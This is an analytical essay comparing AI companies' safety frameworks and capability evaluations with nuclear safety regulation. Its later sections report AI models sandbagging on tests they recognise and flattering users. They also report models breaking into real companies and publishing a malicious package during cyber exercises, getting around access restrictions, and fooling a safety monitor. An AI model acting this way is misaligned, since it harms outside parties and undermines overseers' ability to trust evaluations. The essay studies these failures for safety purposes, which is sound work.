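All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on finding unknown risks, where 10% means that a framework barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon and G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, indicate that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks. Nvidia says that it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve describes a process for discovering kinds of danger it hasn't already listed. On most other subjects, at least one company had a reasonably good practice that the rest could copy, but no company had one for finding unknown risks.

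The scores measure only what companies promise in one document. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because its framework does not mention it. A company could also score well by promising a search and then doing it badly. Reasonable people could disagree about individual scores, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. None of this would turn the near-zero scores into good ones, but the scores show only that companies have not committed to searching, and some may search anyway.

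The ratings also cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not the rewritten one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does address one sort of unknown. Its case about misalignment includes separate claims that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. This is more than most companies attempt, but it concerns hidden versions of a danger already on the list.

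In its 2023 framework, OpenAI committed to continually identifying and analysing unknown categories of catastrophic risk as they emerged. Stelling and colleagues rated the 2025 version and found no such process in it.

### Whether AI events can have a worst case

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby are safety engineers who helped introduce structured safety cases. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they ask how anyone can move from a few illustrative scenarios to a set that is necessary and sufficient. The possible situations are endless, so analysts need a way to represent them. Design-basis events provide one, because engineers can justify bounding cases such as the largest credible tsunami or the biggest projectile that might hit the reactor building. Engineers can also use a probability distribution over events. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that judging what is credible is very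 uncertain, but they value the method because it is systematic.

They are less hopeful about applying it to AI. Because events vary along many dimensions, they think it may be difficult to list a set with adequate coverage, but they don't develop the point much further.

Suppose a scenario has six features, such as who is using the model, what they want, which tools the model can use and who is watching. If each feature has five possible values, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. The analyst would need to examine only one of them if each feature ran from mild to severe and the harm never fell as any feature became more severe, because the combination with every feature at its most severe would bound all the others. Engineers can often approximate this with tsunamis, because more water is usually worse. But nobody can rank "wants to steal money", "wants to spread a disease" and "wants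 to fix a bug quickly" by severity without knowing the rest of the scenario. Without a ranking there is no extreme case, so the analyst has to examine the combinations or find another reason to ignore them.

Another problem is that AI developers often don't know where people will use their models. American regulators certify autopilot software only as part of a particular aircraft, so its designers can study that aircraft and the conditions it will fly in. A general-purpose model may be used in a hospital, a bank or another company's coding tool. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the people who build those applications would have to do much of the hazard analysis.

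Their experience of aviation suggests that choosing the scenarios deserves more attention than it gets. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its specification. The failures came from earlier stages, where engineers decide what could go wrong and what the system must do about it. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not properly dealt with a fault in a single sensor. If AI is similar, making the tests on a fixed list more accurate will do little about the most likely cause of failure.

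Bloomfield and Rushby also complain that nobody has explained how governments and companies chose their current extreme scenarios. They recommend an open assessment of hazards across many applications, followed by close study of representative cases. Small harms belong in the assessment too, because a minor fault can become intolerable when it affects millions of people. This seems like good advice. Representative cases can show engineers how things go wrong in practice, but relying on them gives up valuable assurance, because a system that survives one could still fail in a worse case.

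### The argument over foreseeable paths

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticize the companies more harshly, for treating a list of known scenarios as the whole of the risk. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and they examined frameworks published between late 2023 and early 2025. They accept that experts can imagine frightening scenarios and compile warning signs for each. But they argue that the companies' evidence shows only that they have addressed the paths they know about, which is a much weaker claim than having addressed the important ones.

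Collman and colleagues cite Anthropic's old policy, which required the company to make a compelling case that no threat it left out posed a substantial amount of risk. The policy left out persuasion because Anthropic did not understand it well enough, but they point out that not understanding a danger is no reason to think it small. They want each company to estimate its total risk, including a figure for dangers it hasn't thought of, and to say how much risk it is willing to accept.

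The developers have not answered this essay point by point, but their frameworks contain two replies. The first is that they keep revising their lists. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a living document and had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year. It has added thresholds for AI research and sabotage. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, partly because these might miss emerging risks.

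Revising the list only works, though, if someone notices the danger before it does irreversible harm, and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse shows that even a clear early warning may not change what people do in time. Companies can also remove threats from a list. Anthropic's thresholds, for example, no longer include radiological and nuclear weapons. There may be good reasons for such changes, but Stelling and colleagues found several cases across the industry where companies weakened commitments without clearly explaining why.

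Developers test capabilities that many paths to catastrophe have in common. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its categories a minimal set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe OpenAI could reasonably envision would have to cross, and Google DeepMind similarly looks for the smallest set of capabilities. If this works, a company doesn't have to foresee every path, because even an unforeseen one would require a capability the company already tests for.

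A little probability shows when it works. Anterola and colleagues model an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing that step once the earlier ones have succeeded. No factor is larger than 1, so P can't be larger than the smallest of them. If every path to a biological weapon includes some laboratory step, and the people attempting it succeed at that step only one time in 1,000 even with the model's help, then no path gives them a better chance than that. A bottleneck of this kind does for AI what a bounding case does for a reactor.

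But some steps have alternatives. An intruder can get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a flaw in the software, and if the two methods succeed or fail independently the chance of getting in is

p = 1 − (1 − p_trick)(1 − p_flaw)

If a model gives the intruder a 5% chance by trickery and a 50% chance through a flaw, the overall chance is 52.5%. A developer who tested only trickery would underestimate it by a factor of about ten. Collman and colleagues make the same objection about biology, without the formula. A model might enable an engineered disease because it has deep practical knowledge of biology, because it can learn almost any skill, or because it is good at planning and delegating to others. If any one of these is enough, there is no smallest set of capabilities to test for.

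So the reply is convincing where something outside the model makes the same step necessary on every path, such as handling live material, but much less convincing for cyberattack or sabotage, where a capable model can look for another way. As models get better at finding alternatives, developers will probably lose some of the bottlenecks they now rely on.

Collman and colleagues also observe that capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that crosses one listed threshold may have crossed an unlisted one too. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer therefore has a strong reason to look for other dangerous capabilities as well as adding the safeguard for that category. Similarly, consistently low scores across a whole evaluation suite are some evidence that the model is weak in abilities the suite doesn't cover.

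Their demand for numbers is harder to assess. They present it as normal practice in mature industries, but the nuclear record is mixed, and the NRC gave uncertainty about completeness as a reason not to decide by numbers alone. Collman and colleagues accept that a company's figure for dangers it hasn't imagined would be a guess. At present, a company that ignores unlisted dangers is in effect treating their risk as acceptable, and a figure would mainly serve to expose that assumption and give outsiders something to dispute.

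### The design-basis threat

For sabotage, nuclear regulators use a design-basis threat, which describes an attacker whom a plant's guards must be able to defeat. Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as the security counterpart of a design-basis event. The NRC's version includes well-trained, armed attackers who may split into several teams, use a vehicle bomb and have help from someone inside the plant. The NRC keeps the exact number of attackers and their weapons secret. It also stages mock attacks to test whether the guards would win.

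For an attack, the regulator specifies what the attacker has but not the route. Mock attackers then look for the weakest point, so nobody has to list every way into the building. Separate faults on the same night can no longer be dismissed as an unlikely coincidence, because a saboteur can cause three of them deliberately. The defences may also affect how often attacks happen, because a stronger gate encourages people to try the fence.

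Misuse scenarios for AI look much more like this than like a pipe break, because they specify a person and that person's means. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with something like an undergraduate science degree, and its threshold for new ones concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Red-teamers can play these people and search for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic has a bug bounty programme that rewards participants for reporting potential jailbreaks, and it wants its own red team to become better at finding them than all those participants combined.

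Regulators and companies both have to decide which attackers to leave out of their threat scenarios. American nuclear plant owners do not have to defend against an enemy state, because that is the government's job. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its main security standard was meant to stop. It argued that the weapons threat required many people to get hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is reasonable for that threat. But the army can defend a nuclear plant against the attackers the NRC excludes, and it's less clear who would do that for an AI company.

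The choice of attacker has its own version of the bounding problem. For safeguards, the strongest attacker is usually the right one to plan for, because a filter that stops experts will normally stop beginners. For capability tests it may be the wrong one. What matters there is uplift, the difference that the model makes:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

Suppose a model raises an expert's chance of success from 60% to 65% and a beginner's from almost nothing to 10%. The beginner gains about twice as much, and there are far more beginners, so testing only experts would miss most of the added danger. Experts still need to be tested, because a model could help them make something new that a test of beginners would not reveal. Anthropic and OpenAI are right to have separate thresholds for the two groups.

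The comparison works less well when the attacker is the model itself. A misaligned model inside an AI company would resemble an insider at a nuclear plant, with legitimate access and some knowledge of the defences. The NRC can decide in advance how capable an insider the guards must handle, but a developer has to test each new model to find out how capable it is. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a sufficiently advanced model might manipulate the evidence. The developer would then be choosing its defences using evidence altered by the model they are meant to stop.

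## Setting thresholds and safety margins

In January 1974, after hearings that had begun two years earlier, the US Atomic Energy Commission set criteria, most of them numerical, for judging whether a reactor's emergency cooling was adequate. AI developers define their thresholds with words such as "significantly" and decide for themselves whether a model has reached them.

### The limits for emergency cooling

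A plant's owner has to calculate what would happen after a loss-of-coolant accident. The result must stay within five limits, which appear in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*:

- The cladding, the thin metal tube around the fuel, gets no hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).
- Oxidation uses up no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
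- The reaction between cladding and water produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core keeps a shape that water can still cool.
- Afterwards the core's temperature stays acceptably low, and the plant can remove the remaining heat for as long as the fuel gives it off.

Zirconium in the cladding reacts with steam to form a brittle oxide, so badly oxidised cladding may shatter when cold water reaches it. The limits on shape and long-term cooling are not numerical, so even here regulators have to use some judgement.

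Pessimistic assumptions create margin by making the calculated accident worse than the real one. Suppose, for illustration, that a pipe break would really heat the cladding to 1,700 °F. The analyst assumes extra heat from the fuel, weak pumps and one more failed component, and calculates 2,110 °F. With a limit of 2,200 °F, the calculated margin is 90 °F, but the actual margin would be 500 °F. Regulators add more margin if they set the limit below the temperature at which cladding fails.

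This pessimism constrains the owner. If the calculation had given 2,300 °F, the owner would have had to add cooling or run the fuel at lower power, even if temperatures in a real accident would have stayed well below the limit.

Under the rule, an owner can either use the realistic method described earlier and show a "high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits, or use a model with features prescribed in an appendix to the regulations. The realistic method bases the margin on known uncertainties, while the prescribed method builds it into the assumptions.

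Regulators also planned for mistakes in the calculation. If an error changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F, the owner must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Smaller errors add up regardless of direction, so one that raises the temperature by 30 °F and another that lowers it by 30 °F count as a 60 °F change. This rule seems about strict enough for a plant with 90 °F to spare.

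A fixed limit can fall behind the science. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits because researchers had found more ways for cladding to become brittle. In *Draft Final Rule*, McCree (2016) asked the commissioners, on behalf of the NRC's staff, to approve a final version. In 2022 a petitioner, Ralph Meyer, asked the NRC to drop the temperature and oxidation limits. Both limits were still in the regulation in July 2026.

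### How developers word their biological thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds for biological weapons by the kind of person a model could help, the kind of weapon and the amount of help. AI developers have no numerical threshold for these weapons comparable to the 2,200 °F limit on fuel cladding temperature in US nuclear regulation.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Weapon | Amount of help | Compared with |
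|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Chemical or biological, with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Model can "significantly help" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team | Chemical or biological, with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | Model replaces one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | Best AI models of 2023 |
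| OpenAI, High level | Novices | Known chemical or biological threats | Meaningful help | Tools available in 2021 |

The last column matters because small increases can add up. Suppose that a novice's chance of success starts at 1%, and that each of five successive models adds two percentage points. A developer comparing each model only with the one before it might reasonably call every step small, even though the fifth model is ten points above the starting point. A baseline with a fixed date prevents this sort of creep, so Anthropic's threshold for known weapons would be better with one.

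OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale". They point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattack without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that the company's models had not reached a critical level on biological weapons, citing the company's own evaluations (Axios, *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). Anterola and colleagues complain that companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

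They also try to replace the wording with numbers. For each path to harm they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by a success. The effect of AI is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. If a model raised the number of attempts from 100 to 150 and the chance of success from 2% to 4%, the expected number of successes would rise from two a year to six.

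They could produce an estimate for cyberattack, though they describe many of its inputs as their own illustrative assumptions. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number, presumably because there have been so few biological attacks to count. So for now the thresholds have to keep the words "significantly" and "meaningful", and the tests mostly determine whether a threshold has been crossed.

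### Why a test gives a lower bound

When a model completes a task, testers know that it can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team, Project Naptime, then built better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. With it, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

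GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and Barnett and Thiergart think it is possible but uncertain that newer ones need less scaffolding. A nuclear analyst who is unsure how well a pump performs assumes that it performs badly, which makes the plant look more dangerous. A weak prompt or a missing tool in a capability test has the opposite effect, because it makes the model look safer. Testers therefore have to work hard to correct this underestimate before they can add any safety margin.

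Testers try to close this gap through elicitation. They can let the model reason step by step, sample many answers and keep the best, supply specialist tools, or train a copy further on the dangerous task. They can also test a version without safety training, so that refusals don't hide its capabilities.

For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart say that testers must be better than attackers at eliciting dangerous work from the model. This is a demanding but definite target. Developers have an advantage if only they can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. They lose most of this advantage if someone steals the weights, so a capability test that relies on it also relies on good security. A hostile state might match the testers' skill in any case.

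Barnett and Thiergart think that current evaluations fall short even for misuse. They are more pessimistic about a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that human testers failed to bring out. Their claim that tests can't establish an upper bound on a model's abilities seems right if they mean a guaranteed bound. A developer can still gather fairly good evidence about what a particular kind of attacker could do with the model, and that is most of what the developer needs for biological thresholds based on what a novice could do.

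### What sixty failures show

Suppose that testers ask a model to complete a dangerous task 60 times and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each trial is p, the probability of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. To find the highest rate that fits this result at 95% confidence, set the probability to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The testers can't rule out a success rate of about 5%. At that rate, 10,000 attempts after release would produce about 500 successes. When a large number of trials, n, produces no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n, so 600 failures would lower the limit to about 0.5%, or 50 successes in 10,000 attempts.

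The calculation assumes that:

- the trials are independent and have the same chance of success
- the graders recognise every success
- the test task is as hard as the real one
- the people who later try it are no better at using the model than the testers were

The independence assumption fails easily. If the 60 trials were ten tasks with six attempts each, and the model either can or can't do a given task, the repeats add almost no information, so there are only ten independent results and the limit rises from about 5% to about 26%.

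More trials also don't correct for weak elicitation. Suppose the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts with the testers' prompts but 40% of the time with an attacker's scaffolding. With 10,000 trials, the testers would measure their success rate more precisely, but it would still be 400 times lower than the attacker's. If the developer can fund either 5,000 more trials or a month of a good engineer's work on the scaffolding, the engineer's work is usually more useful.

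Nuclear analysts use almost the same arithmetic. To meet the standard mentioned earlier, 95% confidence that at least 95% of results meet the limit, they need 59 runs of the computer model with randomly drawn inputs and every result inside the limit, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. They draw the uncertain inputs from ranges they can justify with experiments, but nobody has a comparable range for everything people might try with a language model.

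### Buffers between tests

A model can also change after its test, so early safety frameworks were designed to leave a margin between a passing model and a dangerous one. Under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, a model was supposed to pass only if a version with six times as much "effective compute" would still be below the threshold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency.

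The company repeated its tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. If both numbers were sound, the next test would come when effective compute could still grow by a factor of 1.5 before reaching the sixfold limit.

Nobody knew how to show that the sixfold compute buffer was sound. It depended on milder warning signs appearing well before the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this could fail. The gap may be smaller than expected, or a single improvement may produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability together. Nuclear engineers would call the second possibility a cliff edge, and a compute buffer offers little protection against it.

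In a first-year review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as step-by-step reasoning or picking the best of several answers. The company judged the risk minimal in each case.

In October 2024, the next version of the policy, 2.0, dropped both the sixfold buffer and a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. Testers now had to match the effort they would expect from attackers and estimate informally how further progress would change the results. These requirements better describe what elicitation is for, but it's harder to tell whether testers have met them.

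Google DeepMind has since added something like a buffer. An April 2026 update to its account of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces "tracked capability levels" in some areas, which sit below the critical ones. Developers can set an early alarm like this without predicting how far away the danger is. They only need to choose a level that models will probably reach first.

### Fixed tests or case-by-case judgement

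The same 2024 revision dropped tests fixed in advance and instead required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Later versions kept this approach. In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

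Anthropic makes a good argument that tests can lose their validity. A test that was informative in 2023 may now be trivial for every model, and a developer who keeps using it learns nothing. The NRC's cladding limits suggest that an outdated rule can last a long time once it is in place.

But fixed rules make failures visible. Anthropic's old policy was specific enough that the company could report finishing one round of tests three days late, skipping some elicitation and not establishing its buffer. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance, though an outsider might have concluded that the rules were working.

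Fixed rules are also harder to bend under pressure, because people choose the pass mark before they know which valuable product will fail it. How well this works depends on who can change the rules. A nuclear plant's owner can't rewrite the NRC's limits. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, but *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise the policy.

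OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model is evidence for both sides. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the highest cyber threshold. The timing was awkward, whatever the motive. But according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests then led the company to the more cautious judgement that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

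Even a numerical threshold can require a lot of judgment to apply, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. If models would normally improve in a year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in effective compute, doubling the rate means two years' improvement in one year, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). To apply this test, someone has to estimate what the normal rate would have been and how much of the increase is due to AI. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, the company had said that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

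Outside reviewers then disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The filing, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), relied on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on what the company had observed from current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

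Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research effort. Declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast is also the cautious choice. But it is hard to say what evidence would have required Anthropic to declare it a month earlier or allowed it to wait another month. A plant owner whose calculation gives 2,210 °F doesn't have that freedom, because regulators specify both the limit and which calculations are acceptable.

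If developers are going to rely on judgement, outsiders need to be able to check it. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, helps a little because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can now request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. METR had access to a great deal of private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore can't follow most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

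Other companies have similar gaps. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an aspiration and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be challenging.

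A developer could combine the two methods. It could fix a few tests in advance and require safeguards after any bad result, while using judgement to catch dangers that the tests miss. Judgement could then make the outcome stricter but never more lenient. This would cause some false alarms when a test turned out to be too easy, but the developer could replace that test for the next model instead of exempting the current model from safeguards.

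### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a misaligned model might recognise a test of its hacking skill and deliberately underperform. Its failures would then have a common cause, like those of the West German shutdown relays, and treating them as independent would be a serious mistake.

Suppose that a model can do a task half the time, but recognises 95% of test trials and fails those on purpose. Its success rate in testing falls to 2.5%. The chance that testers see no successes in 60 trials is then

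0.975⁶⁰ ≈ 0.22

so more than one time in five they would report a perfect record of failure. If the model recognises 99% of the trials, the chance is about 74%. After release it would succeed half the time, ten times the rate that the sixty failures seemed to allow.

Developers take seriously the possibility that models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's August risk report lists, as a limitation, that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes. In its policy, Anthropic also declines to guarantee that it can keep the risk of sabotage low, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances).

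One remedy is to train the model on the task until it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this may work where people can supply good examples, such as known security flaws, but not for abilities that humans lack, since nobody can write the examples. Testers can also set up a "honeypot", a situation in which the model seems able to do harm unobserved. Bad behaviour there is strong evidence of a problem, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence of safety because the model may have recognised the honeypot.

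A reactor doesn't pose this problem. At a given temperature, zirconium reacts with steam the same way in a laboratory as in an accident. Engineers may still get the conditions wrong, but measuring the metal doesn't change how it reacts. The closest parallel in a nuclear plant is the crew, who know that a simulator exercise carries no risk of a meltdown.

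## Judging what a passed evaluation leaves out

A passed evaluation could do harm if it led people to look less carefully at dangers nobody tested for. President Carter's commission said something like this had happened before Three Mile Island. Four AI cases since 2025 give some idea of whether AI developers do the same.

| Case | Harm on the list? | Route on the list? | Did testing reveal it? | Evidence of diverted attention |
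|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | In OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, but not in its launch tests | No | No, though some testers had doubts | Some |
| Break-ins during cyber tests, July to September 2026 | Yes, as cyberattack | No | Mostly late, from old test records | Weak |
| Actions on real websites, October 2026 | No | No | Yes, but one case took two months | None |
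| Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 | Yes, as cyberattack | Probably | Yes | None, and testing drew attention to the danger |

Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own reports, so their admissions of error deserve more weight than their reassurances.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

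OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial by itself. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI staff tested the model's mathematics, coding and conversation. Their safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance.

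Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impression and the good results, and it launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

So good results did outweigh a warning, as critics of evaluation suites would predict. But the warning was vague, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. The reassuring results also came from general behaviour tests and user ratings, not from tests for weapons or cyberattack capabilities. The case is good evidence that scores can lead people to discount judgement, but much weaker evidence that a list of catastrophic scenarios does the same.

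OpenAI admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its process for the safety risks it tracked. People may have set their priorities by the list of tracked risks, or OpenAI may have considered biological weapons worse than flattery, which is a reasonable view.

A developer can at least state what it left out. Anthropic explicitly excluded sycophancy from its report on the risk of sabotage by its summer 2025 models, so the report should not count as evidence about sycophancy.

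### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It soon found three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

All three happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises.

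One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. A third model broke into an unrelated company but stopped once it identified the target as real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January.

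Anthropic was testing for hacking skill when these break-ins happened, so the harm was familiar even though the way it came about was not. In most cyber scenarios a criminal asks a model for help, whereas here a model went outside an exercise while trying to complete it. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested a cyber exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope.

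Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the prompt had misinformed the models. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 record with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

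Testing deserves partial credit. Anthropic had kept records, so it could find the break-ins afterwards, and when it later widened the search to about 481 million records, it found nothing else as serious. But it hadn't checked its records closely enough to notice the break-ins at the time, and the January one went undetected for about seven months. Two of the affected organisations told Anthropic they hadn't noticed either. Anthropic's checks for misalignment before release had given no warning of anything this severe.

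The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in its own test of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported the problem itself, but by then the test had caused some trouble for outsiders.

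Anthropic then built simulations based on the summer's incidents, and two of them gave very different results for the same model, Mythos 5. In a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, the model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. It never attacked in a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, which also had no honest solution, so a developer who had run only that simulation would have recorded a perfect pass.

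The 82% probably overstates how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the software running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour. The instructions also differed, as those in the Hugging Face version said that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. Such differences are why a pass on one threat scenario can be poor evidence about another, even when the two look similar.

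#### Did good scores hide the problem?

Anthropic blames the break-ins on two kinds of misalignment: reasoning that distorts the evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It had described milder forms of both in earlier reports on its models. For example, one model had justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. These milder cases were warnings, like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, except that Anthropic had published them. It seems to have underestimated how serious the behaviour could become.

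While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of the model. The first was trained on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as an impossible task in which only accepting failure was rewarded. The second was trained without these tasks, and was also trained to ask fewer unnecessary questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but its scores were comparable to an older model's and within the usual variation between runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake, and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

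Of everything in the four cases, this comes closest to showing that a reassuring result did harm. But Anthropic would probably have made the same choice without any tests, because employees already preferred the second version and the scores pointed slightly towards the first. The tests therefore probably didn't cause the mistake, though they were too insensitive to prevent it.

A monitor could have added more false reassurance. When Anthropic ran its sabotage-detection system on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. This monitor is also an AI model, and its input included written reasoning that described the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. If Anthropic had relied on this monitor during the test, the low number of flags would have looked like independent evidence of safety, even though the false claim that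 the environment was simulated explained both the model's actions and the monitor's failure to flag them.

OpenAI's experience suggests that listing a danger doesn't guarantee it enough attention either. Cyberattack was one of its Tracked Categories, yet OpenAI said in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face break-in (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### Actions on ordinary websites

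In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed some less serious incidents from its evaluations and internal use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
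- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during a test. *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic noticed two months later and has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

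A capability threshold could hardly have caught the false tip, because the model needed no dangerous ability to fill in the form, only access to a real one. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't build a weapon or break into a bank hasn't addressed harms like this.

None of this shows that the list drew attention away from the websites. Safety frameworks are for catastrophes, and a company that misses a false form while testing whether its models help with biological weapons may have its priorities right. The incidents matter more as possible precursors to worse ones. Two of the four kinds of incident involve getting around a restriction, and that behavior would be much more dangerous in a stronger model with wider access.

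### The cryptographic weaknesses

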